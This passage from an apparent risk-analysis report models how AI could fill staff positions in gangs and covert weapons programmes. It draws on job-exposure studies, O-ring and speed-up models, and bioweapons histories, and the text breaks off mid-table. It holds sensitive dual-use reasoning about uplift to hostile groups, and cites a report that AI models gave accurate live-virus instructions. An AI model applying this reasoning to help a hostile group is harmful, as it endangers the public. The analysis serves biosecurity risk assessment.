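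The results depend heavily on the score given to tasks that need additional software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) recalculates the 2023 results using different scores for these tasks. At the usual 0.5, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above one half. The figure falls to 5.5 million if such tasks score 0 and rises to 74.1 million if they score 1. The paper argues that no data can settle the right value, because it depends on how much credit to give software that doesn't yet exist. The value is easier to choose for a particular hostile group. A gang should get most of the credit if it has a programmer who can connect an AI system to its files and accounts, and little if it has no programmer.

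Mouchel and colleagues also built their own index, using seven AI models to grade 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task. Each model had to split the task into two to five parts and base its grade on the part that takes the most time. This rule was meant to keep a physical examination, for example, from counting as exposed to AI just because writing the doctor's notes is. In the version the researchers adjusted to match observed use of Claude, general paediatricians score 0.05, down from 0.48 in the 2023 study, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

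People can use AI even for tasks with a low grade. Of 1,288 tasks for which people had used Claude, 304 were in the lowest class in this version of the index. Most of these involved some writing in a job that consisted mainly of other work. An analyst should therefore reserve "not at all" for positions in which AI saves no time, and use "helps" where it saves a little.

Grades also vary with the method and the rater. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares a written rubric with simulations of people using a language model. At least half of tasks are moderately or highly exposed (AI saves a quarter of the time or more) in 68.7% of occupations by the rubric, but in only 46.6% by simulation. Lund and colleagues describe a replication of the 2023 study with three newer AI models as raters, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The raters disagreed most about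 supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, so in a hostile organisation, the leader and the person who runs errands between meetings would both be hard to grade.

Raters don't always diverge so far. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three AI models using the same rubric gave occupations average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. These scores have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with those from 2023, but only 0.38 to 0.43 without the tasks that the raters judged physically infeasible for AI. The paper measures how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, so some of the difference is probably because the two sets of scores measure different things. Even so, much of their agreement seems to come from separating physical work from desk work. For the purchasing office, this suggests that the division into six desk positions and four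 others is more reliable than the estimate that AI can do 75% of the desk work.

An assessment can keep disagreement between raters in its result. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a UK study, scores 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups and carries the differences between its raters through to its estimates. An analyst of the purchasing office could likewise report a need for two to four desk workers instead of three. Grades also need a date. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) keeps the classes of the 2023 scale but redefines them for the AI agents of 2026.

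### The UK civil service study

The closest lawful precedent for the whole procedure is *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 193,497 job adverts from a single large employer, the UK civil service, from 2019 to 2024. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, extracted 1,542,411 tasks from the adverts and scored each from 0 to 1 for how far AI could automate it. Because the adverts don't include how long each task takes, the researchers assumed that each task on the list takes 75% as long as the one before it.

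One of the researchers' examples is a visa-processing job with six tasks. Handling visit visas scores 0.8, remote printing scores 0.9, and the other four tasks score 0.6 or less. The researchers call a task highly exposed if it scores at least 0.7, and the two tasks that qualify take up 53% of the working week. A job counts as replaceable only if highly exposed tasks fill at least 80% of its time. The visa job therefore doesn't count as replaceable, although about half its hours would be freed. It would count if the threshold were 50%.

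After adjusting the sample to represent the whole civil service, they found that 6.7% of staff were in replaceable jobs. Another 76% were in jobs where AI could take over some of the tasks, and 18% were in jobs with no highly exposed tasks. In the jobs that AI could partly do, the median share of time freed was 31%. AI would free 48% of the time in the lowest-paid tenth of these jobs, compared with 21% in the highest-paid tenth.

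These results depend heavily on how the researchers classify a job. Only about 4% of adverts pass the 80% threshold. The researchers also sorted the adverts into four groups by the average and spread of their task scores, and the most exposed group contains 17.7% of the adverts. They described many of the jobs in that group as feasible for AI to automate in full.

Ledingham and colleagues leave out the merging step. They assume that people in partly automated jobs stay and spend the freed time on their remaining tasks. They value this extra work at £5.2 billion a year, compared with £1.1 billion in salaries from the replaceable jobs. The freed time comes to 5.2 million hours a week, which at 37 hours each is the work of about 140,000 people, or 27% of the civil service. That is four times the share in replaceable jobs. A government would struggle to merge so many partial jobs across departments,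 and might not want to. Six people in one office could divide up the remaining tasks far more easily, so the study's displacement figure is probably a poor guide to how far AI could reduce the headcount of a small group.

The study also gives a rough estimate of how much work supervising AI might create. In one extension, the language model proposed new tasks for the redesigned jobs, many of which involved checking AI's output or managing its risks. Risk management rose from 9% of working time to more than 21%, which the researchers think is too high because a large organisation would give much of this work to a central team. The increase of roughly 12 percentage points is close to the share in the invented office, where checking takes up 12% of the remaining human hours. But the study's figure is based on a language model's suggestions, and nobody has timed civil servants doing the new jobs.

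The researchers checked the scores against human judgement by having four people with AI expertise score 100 of the tasks. The experts' rankings matched the language model's moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.67, though the model tended to give higher scores. The experts agreed poorly with one another, at 0.526 on a measure of agreement for which 0.67 is the usual minimum. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer the language model's consistency. But the model could be making the same errors consistently, and the experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard for checking its scores.

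### When would an organisation hand over the position?

Even if AI can fill a position, the organisation may decide against it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* reduces the decision to one comparison. AI replaces a person when

cost of AI + λ × risk of AI < cost of person + λ × risk of person,

where λ is the weight that the organisation gives to risk. The cost of AI can include supervision, and its risk covers unreliable work, legal exposure and damage to reputation.

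The paper applies this rule to a hypothetical professional services firm of 341 people, with a chief executive, three further layers of management and 256 analysts. A human analyst costs $94,000 a year, plus $7,500 for the risk of errors and resignations. An AI analyst costs about $11,000, plus $30,000 for risk. The firm should therefore replace its analysts, even though most of the AI's cost is the allowance for risk. Because the rule compares two totals, a small drop in the cost or risk of AI can lead the firm to replace a whole layer of staff at once. The paper predicts long periods of stability followed by sudden reorganisations, but doesn't test the prediction on real firms.

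A secret organisation would put different numbers into the same rule. Suppose a recruit costs $50,000 a year, a mediocre AI system costs $60,000, and λ is 1. A lawful firm might put the risk of the recruit at $5,000 and the risk of the AI at $20,000, in which case it should hire the person. A gang that fears informers might put the risk of the recruit at $40,000 and the risk of the AI at the same $20,000. It should choose the AI, which totals $80,000 compared with $90,000 for the recruit, even though the system is no better than the one the firm rejected. The risk a recruit poses to a gang is much harder to estimate than a salary, and an analyst could get almost any answer by changing that figure.

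The hierarchy can also change in the model. When AI takes over some of the coordination in the hypothetical firm, the four layers of management become three, and managers each supervise about six to eight people instead of four. This depends on AI making a layer redundant, which the paper assumes.

The model can also predict that middle managers are the most likely to lose their jobs, but this result depends on a similar assumption. In the example, replacing the chief executive would save the most per person. Middle managers rank highest only after the paper multiplies each saving by a feasibility score, which it sets at 0.25 for the chief executive and 1 for middle managers.

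### Unknown staff lists and changing organisations

Ledingham and colleagues had access to nearly every civil service advert over six years and still had to guess how long each task took. They warn that adverts tend to list a job's more attractive tasks and leave out routine administration. An analyst studying a secret organisation would usually have even less evidence, perhaps court records, seized papers or the accounts of former members. These sources mostly describe groups that the authorities have caught or that people have left, and such groups may have organised their staff differently from those still operating.

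Filling the gaps with a lawful job description can give the wrong grade. Ledingham and colleagues scored the standard tasks listed for an economist in the international classification of jobs at 0.74 on average, and those listed in O*NET at 0.65. Some earlier studies class a job as highly automatable at 0.7, so the economist's job qualifies on one list but not the other. Scores for the 2,773 economist adverts in the civil service data varied widely around both figures. An illicit purchasing clerk's job may differ from a lawful one's by at least as much.

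A complete staff list would still describe the organisation as it was before it had AI. The invented office might keep all ten people and try to buy more. If two of the six desk workers moved to the other kind of work, six people would be doing what four did before, and the four still at their desks could use AI to keep up with the paperwork. The office could then handle 50% more purchases, but only if the two who moved could provide the signatures or win the trust that the job requires. If they couldn't, the office could still handle only its present volume, however much of the desk work AI did, because only the original four could do the other work.

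## When does filling many positions matter more than solving one hard task?

AI help with desk work might not lead to any extra purchases in the purchasing office but might double what the staff of a different organisation achieve. The effect depends on how the parts of the work combine.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wanted to explain how small differences in workers' skill could lead to huge differences in income between countries. He named his model after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them malfunctioned. In the model, making a product takes *n* tasks, each with a quality *q* between 0 and 1. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5% chance of ruining the product, or it can mean that the product always keeps 95% of its value. Leaving aside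 capital and the product's price, the result is the qualities multiplied together:

success = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

The table applies this to an invented ten-step project, with *q* as each step's chance of success.

| Starting point | What AI changes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.9 | One step rises to 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | All ten rise to 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
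| One step at 0.01, nine at 0.9 | The hard step rises to 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| One step at 0.01, nine at 0.9 | The other nine rise to 0.97 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| One step at 0.01, nine at 0.6 | The hard step rises to 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

If each of ten steps has a 0.9 chance of success, making one step nearly perfect barely raises the overall chance of success, while a modest improvement to all ten more than doubles it. If one step has only a 0.01 chance, fixing that step matters far more than improving the rest, as in the earlier six-step calculation.

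Raising a step's quality multiplies the result by the new quality divided by the old. Improving a step at 0.9 can therefore add at most 11%, but improving a step at 0.01 could raise the result a hundredfold. Suppose AI can either raise one weak step to 0.9 or raise the nine others from 0.9 to 0.97. The two are equally useful when the weak step starts at about 0.46. Below that level, the constraint is concentrated enough for a task-based assessment to capture most of the uplift. A role-based assessment will capture more if the weak step starts higher, because the constraint is then spread across the staff.

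In the last row of the table, AI improves the hard step as much as before, but the project's chance of success stays below 1% because the group does everything else poorly. Kremer finds the same pattern among firms. Those with good workers in all the other tasks gain the most from a good worker in the last one, so they bid the most for that person. A task-based assessment that assumes a competent team around the hard step will overstate how much AI helps a group that lacks such a team.

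Filling one weak position also increases the gain from filling the next. Suppose a group has seven steps that each succeed with probability 0.9 and three at 0.5, because nobody on its staff does those three properly. Its chance of completing all ten is 6%. If AI raises the three to 0.9 one at a time, that chance rises to 11%, 19% and then 35%. An analyst who tested AI in each position separately would find gains of about five percentage points each, or 14 in total, but filling all three adds 29.

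One badly filled position can undo the gains from filling the others well. If AI raises the chance of success at nine steps to 0.97 but does the tenth at 0.5, the project's chance of success is 0.38, compared with 0.35 when people did all ten at 0.9. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting across an economy cuts production by 75%.

More reliable staff might also lead a group to attempt something harder. Kremer shows that firms with better workers choose products that involve more tasks, because each task is less likely to go wrong. If each step has a 90% chance of success, a ten-step project has a 35% chance. If each step has a 97% chance, a group could take on a 34-step project at about the same odds.

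### What happens to the work that people keep

Kremer's model describes people working with other people. Labour economists have done related work on what happens when machines take over some of the tasks. They also call this work task-based, but they use it to study wages and employment.

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) divides work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine tasks, for which nobody can write the rules down. In their model, computers replace people in routine tasks and make people more productive in nonroutine ones. A lawyer, for example, does better legal research with a comprehensive search of earlier cases. US data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model fairly well. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine work, and the shift was concentrated in industries that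 were adopting computers quickly. The shift was small in the 1960s, before most of these industries had computers.

Machines can now drive through city traffic and read handwritten cheques, both of which Autor and colleagues gave as examples of nonroutine work. Their point that a machine can take over a job without doing every part of it has held up better. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, even though they couldn't verify a signature or make conversation. AI could likewise take over a position in a gang without doing everything a person in that position did, if the gang could manage without the rest.

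The work still left to people limits the result less when other work can easily make up for it. Under the formula that Autor and colleagues use, with equal weight on routine and nonroutine work, four times as much routine work doubles output, and adding more can raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that tasks are much poorer substitutes, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. With two equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 (a value below 1 means that more of one task makes up poorly for too little of another), four times as much of one task raises output by 60%, and an infinite amount only doubles it. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that disagreement about such bottlenecks is largely why economists expect far less growth from AI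 than AI researchers do. For a hostile organisation, the right assumption depends on the goal. A gang that extorts many small companies might make up for clumsy negotiation by sending more letters, but a group building a weapon can't make up for one that doesn't work by doing more paperwork.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes three effects of new technology on the demand for workers. It displaces people from some tasks, it raises productivity and so increases demand for people in the remaining tasks, and it creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Displacement can be large while the productivity gain is small, especially when the workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better. This may be the case when a lawful firm replaces a low-paid clerk with AI. Role addition displaces nobody, so an analyst of misuse should look mainly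 at the productivity gain.

Automation can also change who is able to do the rest of a job. In an essay for EIG, the economist Joshua Gans describes software that takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and leaves the clerk to handle exceptions and clients. Fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software took over the most expert part of a job instead, more people could do the rest. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses this mechanism to explain how one technology can make some occupations harder to enter and others easier. A secret group with few candidates would gain more from AI that does the expert part, because a trusted but unqualified sympathiser could then take the position.

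*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) combines this work with Kremer's model. Output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities, and each worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

The gang's leader could benefit in this way. Suppose the leader spends five hours a week on each of ten tasks, and the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If AI takes over five tasks, the leader can spend ten hours on each of the others and double their quality, which multiplies the result by 2⁵, or 32. AI could then do its five tasks half as well as the leader did, and the overall result would be no worse. From the version of the model that Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out, it follows that automating *k* of *n* tasks improves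 the result when

AI's quality ÷ the person's previous quality > ((*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*)^((*n* − *k*) ÷ *k*).

With ten tasks, AI has to reach 39% of the person's quality if it takes over one, 50% if it takes over five and 77% if it takes over nine. If it takes over all ten, nobody is left to use the freed time, so AI has to match the person's quality.

These figures overstate the benefit of AI, because doubling the time spent on a task rarely doubles its quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, AI that takes over five of the ten tasks has to reach 71%. A task that already succeeds nine times in ten can't succeed twice as often. The leader would gain most from the freed time if the tasks were going badly because one person had too many of them.

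Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the value of automating one task depends on which others a firm has automated, so firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once even if AI improves gradually. They also find that workers' pay can rise under partial automation, because machines increase the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. They therefore argue that exposure scores, which average over a job's tasks, overstate how many people AI will displace when the tasks depend on one another. In a gang, the person who still handles the money might not be paid more, but the others would depend on that person more, and arresting that person would do more damage.

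Imas adds that a job with few tasks is easier to eliminate. If AI takes over one task, a job with 20 tasks still needs a person, but a job consisting only of that task doesn't. In a group of four, everyone does many different things, so AI is more likely to lighten everyone's workload than to replace anyone. An organisation large enough to employ a full-time translator could replace the translator with AI.

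The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks AI to find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then reads only the report. Checking the report takes as long as it would if AI had only drafted it, although AI could have made mistakes at more steps. It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person would do better, if the occasional error is less of a burden than handing the work back and forth.

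This affects the calculation for the purchasing office, which assumed that every hour's worth of AI work needs checking. If AI compares prices, writes to the supplier and translates the letter, one person might check only the letter. The saving is smaller if someone has to make a phone call between steps. Similarly, Demirer and colleagues found in records of how people use Claude that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps, and does a smaller share of the work when the steps it is good at are scattered. They used a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but got similar results from business processes that practitioners had ordered.

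### The limit on speed

Filling positions can also save time, but the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much. If AI makes 80% of a project's sequential work instant, the other 20% takes as long as before, and the whole project goes at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*).

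If AI does the 80% ten times as fast rather than instantly, the project goes 3.6 times as fast. Checking also reduces the gain. *Augment Engineering* (2026), a paper on combining several AI tools, treats human review between tools as a part of the work that more automation can't remove. If instant AI work needs checking that takes 5% of the project's original time, the project can go at most four times as fast, instead of five.

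The share must be of elapsed time, which may differ from the share of working hours. Suppose a purchase takes ten weeks, of which four are one person's full-time work and six are spent waiting for the supplier. AI that makes 80% of the work instant shortens the purchase from 10 weeks to 6.8, making it only about 1.5 times as fast. But the person now spends 32 hours on each purchase instead of 160, and could manage five times as many at once. If the work happens during the wait, AI saves the same number of hours but doesn't make the purchase any faster. An analyst should count weeks when the concern is a group racing to finish one project, and hours when it is a group running many small projects.

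Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their simulations, growth speeds up slowly because output depends on the tasks that people still do, and it explodes only once AI has automated the last of these weak links. A hostile organisation is much smaller and may need only one success, so their dates for the economy have little bearing on it. But it faces the same problem if its project can't succeed without the last unautomated task.

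### Where the assumptions fail

The O-ring numbers apply to a group that tries each step once. If the group can notice a failure and try again, with the same chance each time, a step with a 0.9 chance of success will succeed within two tries 99% of the time. A ten-step project then has a 90% chance of success, up from 35%. One retry at each step improves the project's chances more than AI that raises all ten steps to 0.97. Retries require someone to notice the failure and have time to repeat the work, which is a good reason to count supporting positions.

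Filling more positions can let an organisation attempt a hard step more times, which helps if failures are due to chance. A step with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. But the 1% might instead mean that only one group in a hundred has anyone who can do the step. The other 99 groups would then keep failing however often they tried, unless somebody learned from the failures or AI supplied the missing knowledge.

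Failures are also more damaging at some points than at others. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers complete a product in stages and discard it as soon as they find a mistake. A late mistake wastes more of the earlier work, so the best workers take the last stages. Rembrandt, for example, had assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. By the same reasoning, a group with unreliable AI should use it for early work that is easy to repeat. But if a failure would expose the group, the group may not get another try.

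Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a task, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. He allows an exception for backups, such as a second pilot who can take over if the first fails. There may also be another way to do the task, as when farmers replaced hand tools with an ox and plough, and later with a tractor. If a group could avoid the step at 0.01 by taking a longer route of twelve steps at 0.9 each, its chance of success would rise from 0.4% to 28%. The longer route might need more staff than the group has, and AI that filled those positions would then matter a great deal, even if it didn't help with the hard step. Similarly, the invented gang gives up on large companies and extorts small ones.

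Choosing among many potential victims can also substitute for solving a hard task. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. An attacker may need every step of its own plan to work but only one part of the victim's organisation to fail. With enough staff to examine many potential victims, it can choose the one whose weakest part it already knows how to attack.

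Finally, the model assumes that mistakes are independent. If one cause decided the outcome of all ten steps, they would succeed or fail together, and a project whose steps each had a 90% chance of success would have a 90% chance overall instead of 35%. This could happen to some extent if copies of one AI model filled all ten positions, since an AI that understood the project well might do well at every step.

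Shared errors do more harm when a group relies on copies of a model to check one another. Suppose each checker misses 10% of mistakes. Two independent checkers would both miss 1%, while two copies that always missed the same mistakes would still miss 10%. If half of each copy's misses were shared and the rest independent, the pair would miss about 5.3%, and adding more copies could never bring that below 5%. These percentages are invented, and the real overlap would depend on the models, their instructions and the information they had.

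Repeated attempts can fail for the same reason. Ten independent attempts at a project, each with a 35% chance of success, would produce at least one success 99% of the time. But if success depended on a single fact, and the AI had a 35% chance of getting it right in every attempt and a 65% chance of getting it wrong in every attempt, ten attempts would still have only a 35% chance of producing a success. A group that fills every position with copies of one model gains many workers, but they may all make the same error. A human newcomer with a different education or a model from another developer might spot it.

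## Which staff mattered in past weapons programmes?

Few past cases can help test whether weapons projects fail because they lack one skill or because they lack a working organisation. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have run biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale.

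The largest programme was therefore one of the two that got furthest, but its staff may not be the reason. A government that hires tens of thousands of people also spends heavily and keeps the programme running for decades. Cross and Carus argue that countries lost interest in biological weapons mainly because they had little military use. Some small programmes may have ended because nobody in the government or the army wanted the weapons, however capable their scientists were.

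### Why written instructions weren't enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) makes the fullest case that organisation was the main obstacle. Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar who has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, compares those two countries' programmes with three smaller ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. In her account, materials and equipment were easier to get than people who knew how to use them.

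Much of that know-how was tacit. In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes what one person knows, what a team knows together and what an organisation has built into its working habits. No single member holds all of a team's knowledge, so much of it is lost when the team breaks up. If she is right, a group that recruits one brilliant scientist from a successful programme gains only a fraction of its capability.

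One of her main examples is a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which had to produce an anthrax weapon that scientists in Russia had designed. The plant belonged to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that ran much of the Soviet programme from the 1970s. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that the plant's staff received a sample and 400 pages of documents and tried for two years without success. Then the designers came to work alongside them. Even with their help, adapting the process to the new site took another three years, and the result differed from the original design.

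Vector, another Biopreparat centre, opened in the 1970s with leading virologists from the Novosibirsk area. They spent their first five years learning weapons work, even though specialists from another facility were training them. American veterans, who had no earlier programme to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Both figures are people's recollections of how long they took to feel competent, and a group content with a cruder result might need less time.

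If knowledge belongs to teams, then continuity of staff matters too. Alex Spelling, reviewing the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), repeats an example from the American nuclear programme. In the early 2000s, the government tried to reproduce a foam used in its warheads, but specialists had retired since the Cold War, and the work ran into problems and rising costs. After the Soviet collapse, non-proliferation programmes paid weapons scientists to stay in their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but later concluded that it had also kept dangerous teams together at some institutes.

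### Secrecy and the choice of staff

A secret programme has to limit what its staff tell one another, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague at another site has solved the same problem, or even that the colleague exists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an article also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that such obstacles held back small state programmes and terrorists as well as the large programmes, and that secrecy made the obstacles worse.

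Secrecy also affects whom a programme appoints. Leaders want people who won't defect, and loyal people aren't always competent. Iraq began with some capable scientists and replaced them with loyalists. In South Africa, a dentist loyal to the programme's head ran one of the facilities. An incompetent manager may increase secrecy to hide the lack of progress.

The Soviet programme had enough staff to divide labour much more finely than these small programmes, but it coordinated their work badly. Its facilities were far apart, and the military services and individual scientists competed with one another. The KGB, the Communist Party and the state-run trade unions had representatives in every facility, and staff often falsified results. Some directors made real progress, but the fragmentation kept their advances from reaching other sites.

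The roundtable emphasises two management positions. A "heterogeneous engineer" maintains political and financial support for a project, as General Leslie Groves did for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A "transactional engineer" connects the teams inside it, as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. The American biological programme had no equivalent of Groves, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly blames this for its stop-and-go projects.

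Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, asks how a programme as badly organised as the Soviet one achieved anything. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by shielding scientists from Moscow, whereas Iraq's scientists had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that political interference reached every Soviet facility. She adds that South Africa's programme was free of such interference, and that its director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom to enrich himself. She also notes that by the 1960s the Soviets had achieved about as much as the Americans, despite having started 20 years earlier.

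The available cases are good evidence that poor organisation slowed the five programmes down, but they can't show how much one good coordinator would have helped. The book explains the programmes' outcomes by eight factors, several of which tend to occur together. For example, secret programmes also tended to have unqualified managers and little contact between teams.

### Aum Shinrikyo's dozen

Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. Yuki, Hough and colleagues studied the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) through interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages,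 summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

By 1995, the sect Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. But its founder, Shoko Asahara, relied on an inner circle of roughly a dozen people. They carried out murders and attacks themselves, while ordinary members helped to staff the production sites, often probably without knowing what the sites were for. An analyst listing the positions that mattered would therefore count much closer to a dozen people than 10,000.

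Sources disagree about the group's expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests in the interview that the staff had no useful training in biology, while other writers say the sect had microbiologists. Bleek, who is more specific and closer to the people involved, describes a scientist trained in the wrong speciality. He reports that the head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then begun doctoral work in virology, but had no practical experience with bacteria, which the programme used.

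Aum Shinrikyo's programme was also badly managed, which is harder to attribute to a missing skill. The group tested one of its products on mice, saw no effect and used it in attacks anyway. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and showed no signs of illness. In 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police didn't know about them. It started again in 1992 with a different agent, apparently on Asahara's whim, and returned to the first a year later. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the group lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

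Bleek thinks the group failed as much because of bungling as because the work was inherently difficult, and that even if it had overcome the obstacles that stopped it, several others would have stopped it instead. This is the bad case in the O-ring model, where most steps are weak and fixing any one of them achieves little.

Organisational problems may not fully explain why the sect failed with biological weapons, since the same leaders, with the same money and need for secrecy, made sarin that killed people. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch, Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, the need for hands-on skill explains the different results. But the two efforts had different specialists, and the sect's chemists may simply have been better than its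 biologists.

### Small operations that worked

The Rajneeshee attack of 1984 needed nothing like the staff of a state programme. A few followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned restaurant customers in Oregon with salmonella to try to influence a local election. They made hundreds of people ill. Nobody died, as Olvera notes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, part of a 2026 series for the Golden Gate Institute for AI.

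Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left the case out of her book because she counts only weapons that could cause mass casualties. Her definition is reasonable, but it excludes most of what a small group might achieve. Hymans makes a similar point about South Africa's programme, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes as a failure. The programme succeeded in its main task of supplying assassination weapons, and he argues that a government with more ambitious aims would have organised it differently.

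A lone attacker may also rely on an organisation built by others. The FBI concluded that one scientist at a US government laboratory, acting alone, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had decades of training and a working laboratory, so counting him as a staff of one would leave out the people who made his work possible.

### Can tacit knowledge be put into words?

The strongest challenge to all this comes from a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge and so may create false confidence. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document the steps of producing viruses. From these examples, they identify what makes a technical project succeed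 and argue that language models can describe it in words.

Brent and McKelvey then questioned three AI models from 2024 about producing a live virus, and report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance. They conclude that AI can already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. In their view, a lone attacker lacks mainly a good adviser, a role AI can fill.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own examples gives them some support. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported sapphire quality measurements so high that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. Later, a Russian scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick, which was to grease a thread with human skin oil instead of animal fat. After about a year of practice, the hosts matched the Soviet results. She uses the story to show that scientists persist once they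 have seen that something is possible. But the trick fits in a sentence, so an adviser could have passed it on by letter, though the hosts would still have needed the year of practice.

Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, and they disagree with Brent and McKelvey. In *Tacit Knowledge*, the second part of her series, she compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from a mentor and through repeated failure. Students may need more than 50 attempts to master even the basic skill of moving small amounts of liquid. A beginner working alone might not learn for weeks why an experiment failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that tips people can write down are only one kind of tacit knowledge, and that a novice can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong.

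In a comment under Olvera's essay, a reader who has worked with DNA calls the barrier exaggerated, saying that ordinary coordination and first-year training are enough for most of the techniques she describes. The reader also doubts that another group would repeat Aum's "freakish incompetence". Two of Olvera's experts estimated how many Americans have both the skill and the access to misuse virus genomes. One put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, and the other at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice somebody using a laboratory at night. Whether colleagues would notice depends on the organisation, so no test of an AI model's biology could settle it.

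Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. Brent and McKelvey's example of a lone success comes from chemistry, the field in which Danzig thinks a recipe helps most. Their dialogues are evidence that AI can give good instructions, but not that a beginner could carry them out. Olvera's interviewees know how people usually learn laboratory work, but there may be other ways to learn it. Their judgements may also depend on how they are asked. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, he first said that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages. He named further expertise they would need at each one, and concluded that they would need a team. American veterans changed their minds in the same way.

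The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the best direct evidence, and it offers some support to each side. Its null result counts against Brent and McKelvey, who put their questions to older models than the novices used. But many of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which suggests that practitioners may overestimate how much some techniques depend on a mentor. The trial didn't test whether the same is true of the knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes to teams, because every participant worked alone.

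### Which positions could AI have filled?

The table matches failures in these programmes with the positions that might have prevented them. The last two columns are inferences from the history, since nobody has tested AI in such a position.

| What went wrong | Who might have prevented it | Could AI fill the position? |
|---|---|---|
| Aum's chief biologist had trained in the wrong speciality | A scientific adviser | Largely, if the staff could recognise bad advice |
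| Aum used a product that had failed its own test | A manager with the power to stop the attack | It could point out the failure, but Asahara could ignore it |
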